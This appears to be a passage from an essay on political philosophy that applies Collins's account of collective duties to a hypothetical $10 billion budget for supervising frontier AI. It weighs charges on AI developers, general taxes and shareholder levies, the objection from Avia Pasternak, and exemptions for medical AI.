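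Suppose American supervision of frontier AI costs $10 billion a year, and that 60% of the duty comes from contributing to the risk, 30% from capacity and 10% from benefit. On Collins's view, frontier companies and others who create the risk should pay $6 billion, perhaps through a charge on large training runs. General taxes that fall more heavily on the rich should raise $3 billion, and a tax on profits from AI stocks should raise the other $1 billion.

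If some contributors are bankrupt and $2 billion of their share is missing, Collins would divide that amount between the remaining sources in their existing ratio of three to one. General taxpayers would then pay $4.5 billion in all and shareholders $1.5 billion. The government may do this only if capacity and benefit justify the extra payments by themselves, because the people making them had no part in the harm those payments cover.

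Avia Pasternak, another philosopher, argues that citizens acting in solidarity should share such costs equally. Collins replies with the example of teenagers who move furniture for pocket money. One of them carelessly drops a bookcase on a child's foot, and it seems unfair to make his careful friends pay an equal part of the medical bill. The reply works well for a nurse who has never invested in AI or had any say over it, but less well for voters who knowingly chose a government that promised to race.

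Collins also warns against taking ability too literally. If Britain has a duty to treat climate refugees because it can train and pay doctors, taxpayers generally should bear the cost, not the doctors. Likewise, a government that needs skilled AI testers should pay them well instead of expecting them to work cheaply because few others can do the job.

A tax on AI companies can't fall exactly on those who have a duty to pay it, since the companies may pass it on to schools and hospitals that use their models. A slowdown could also delay new medicines for patients who did nothing to create the danger. A government that slows AI should therefore exempt narrow medical systems that pose little risk, and spend some of the money it raises from developers on speeding up medical research by other means.
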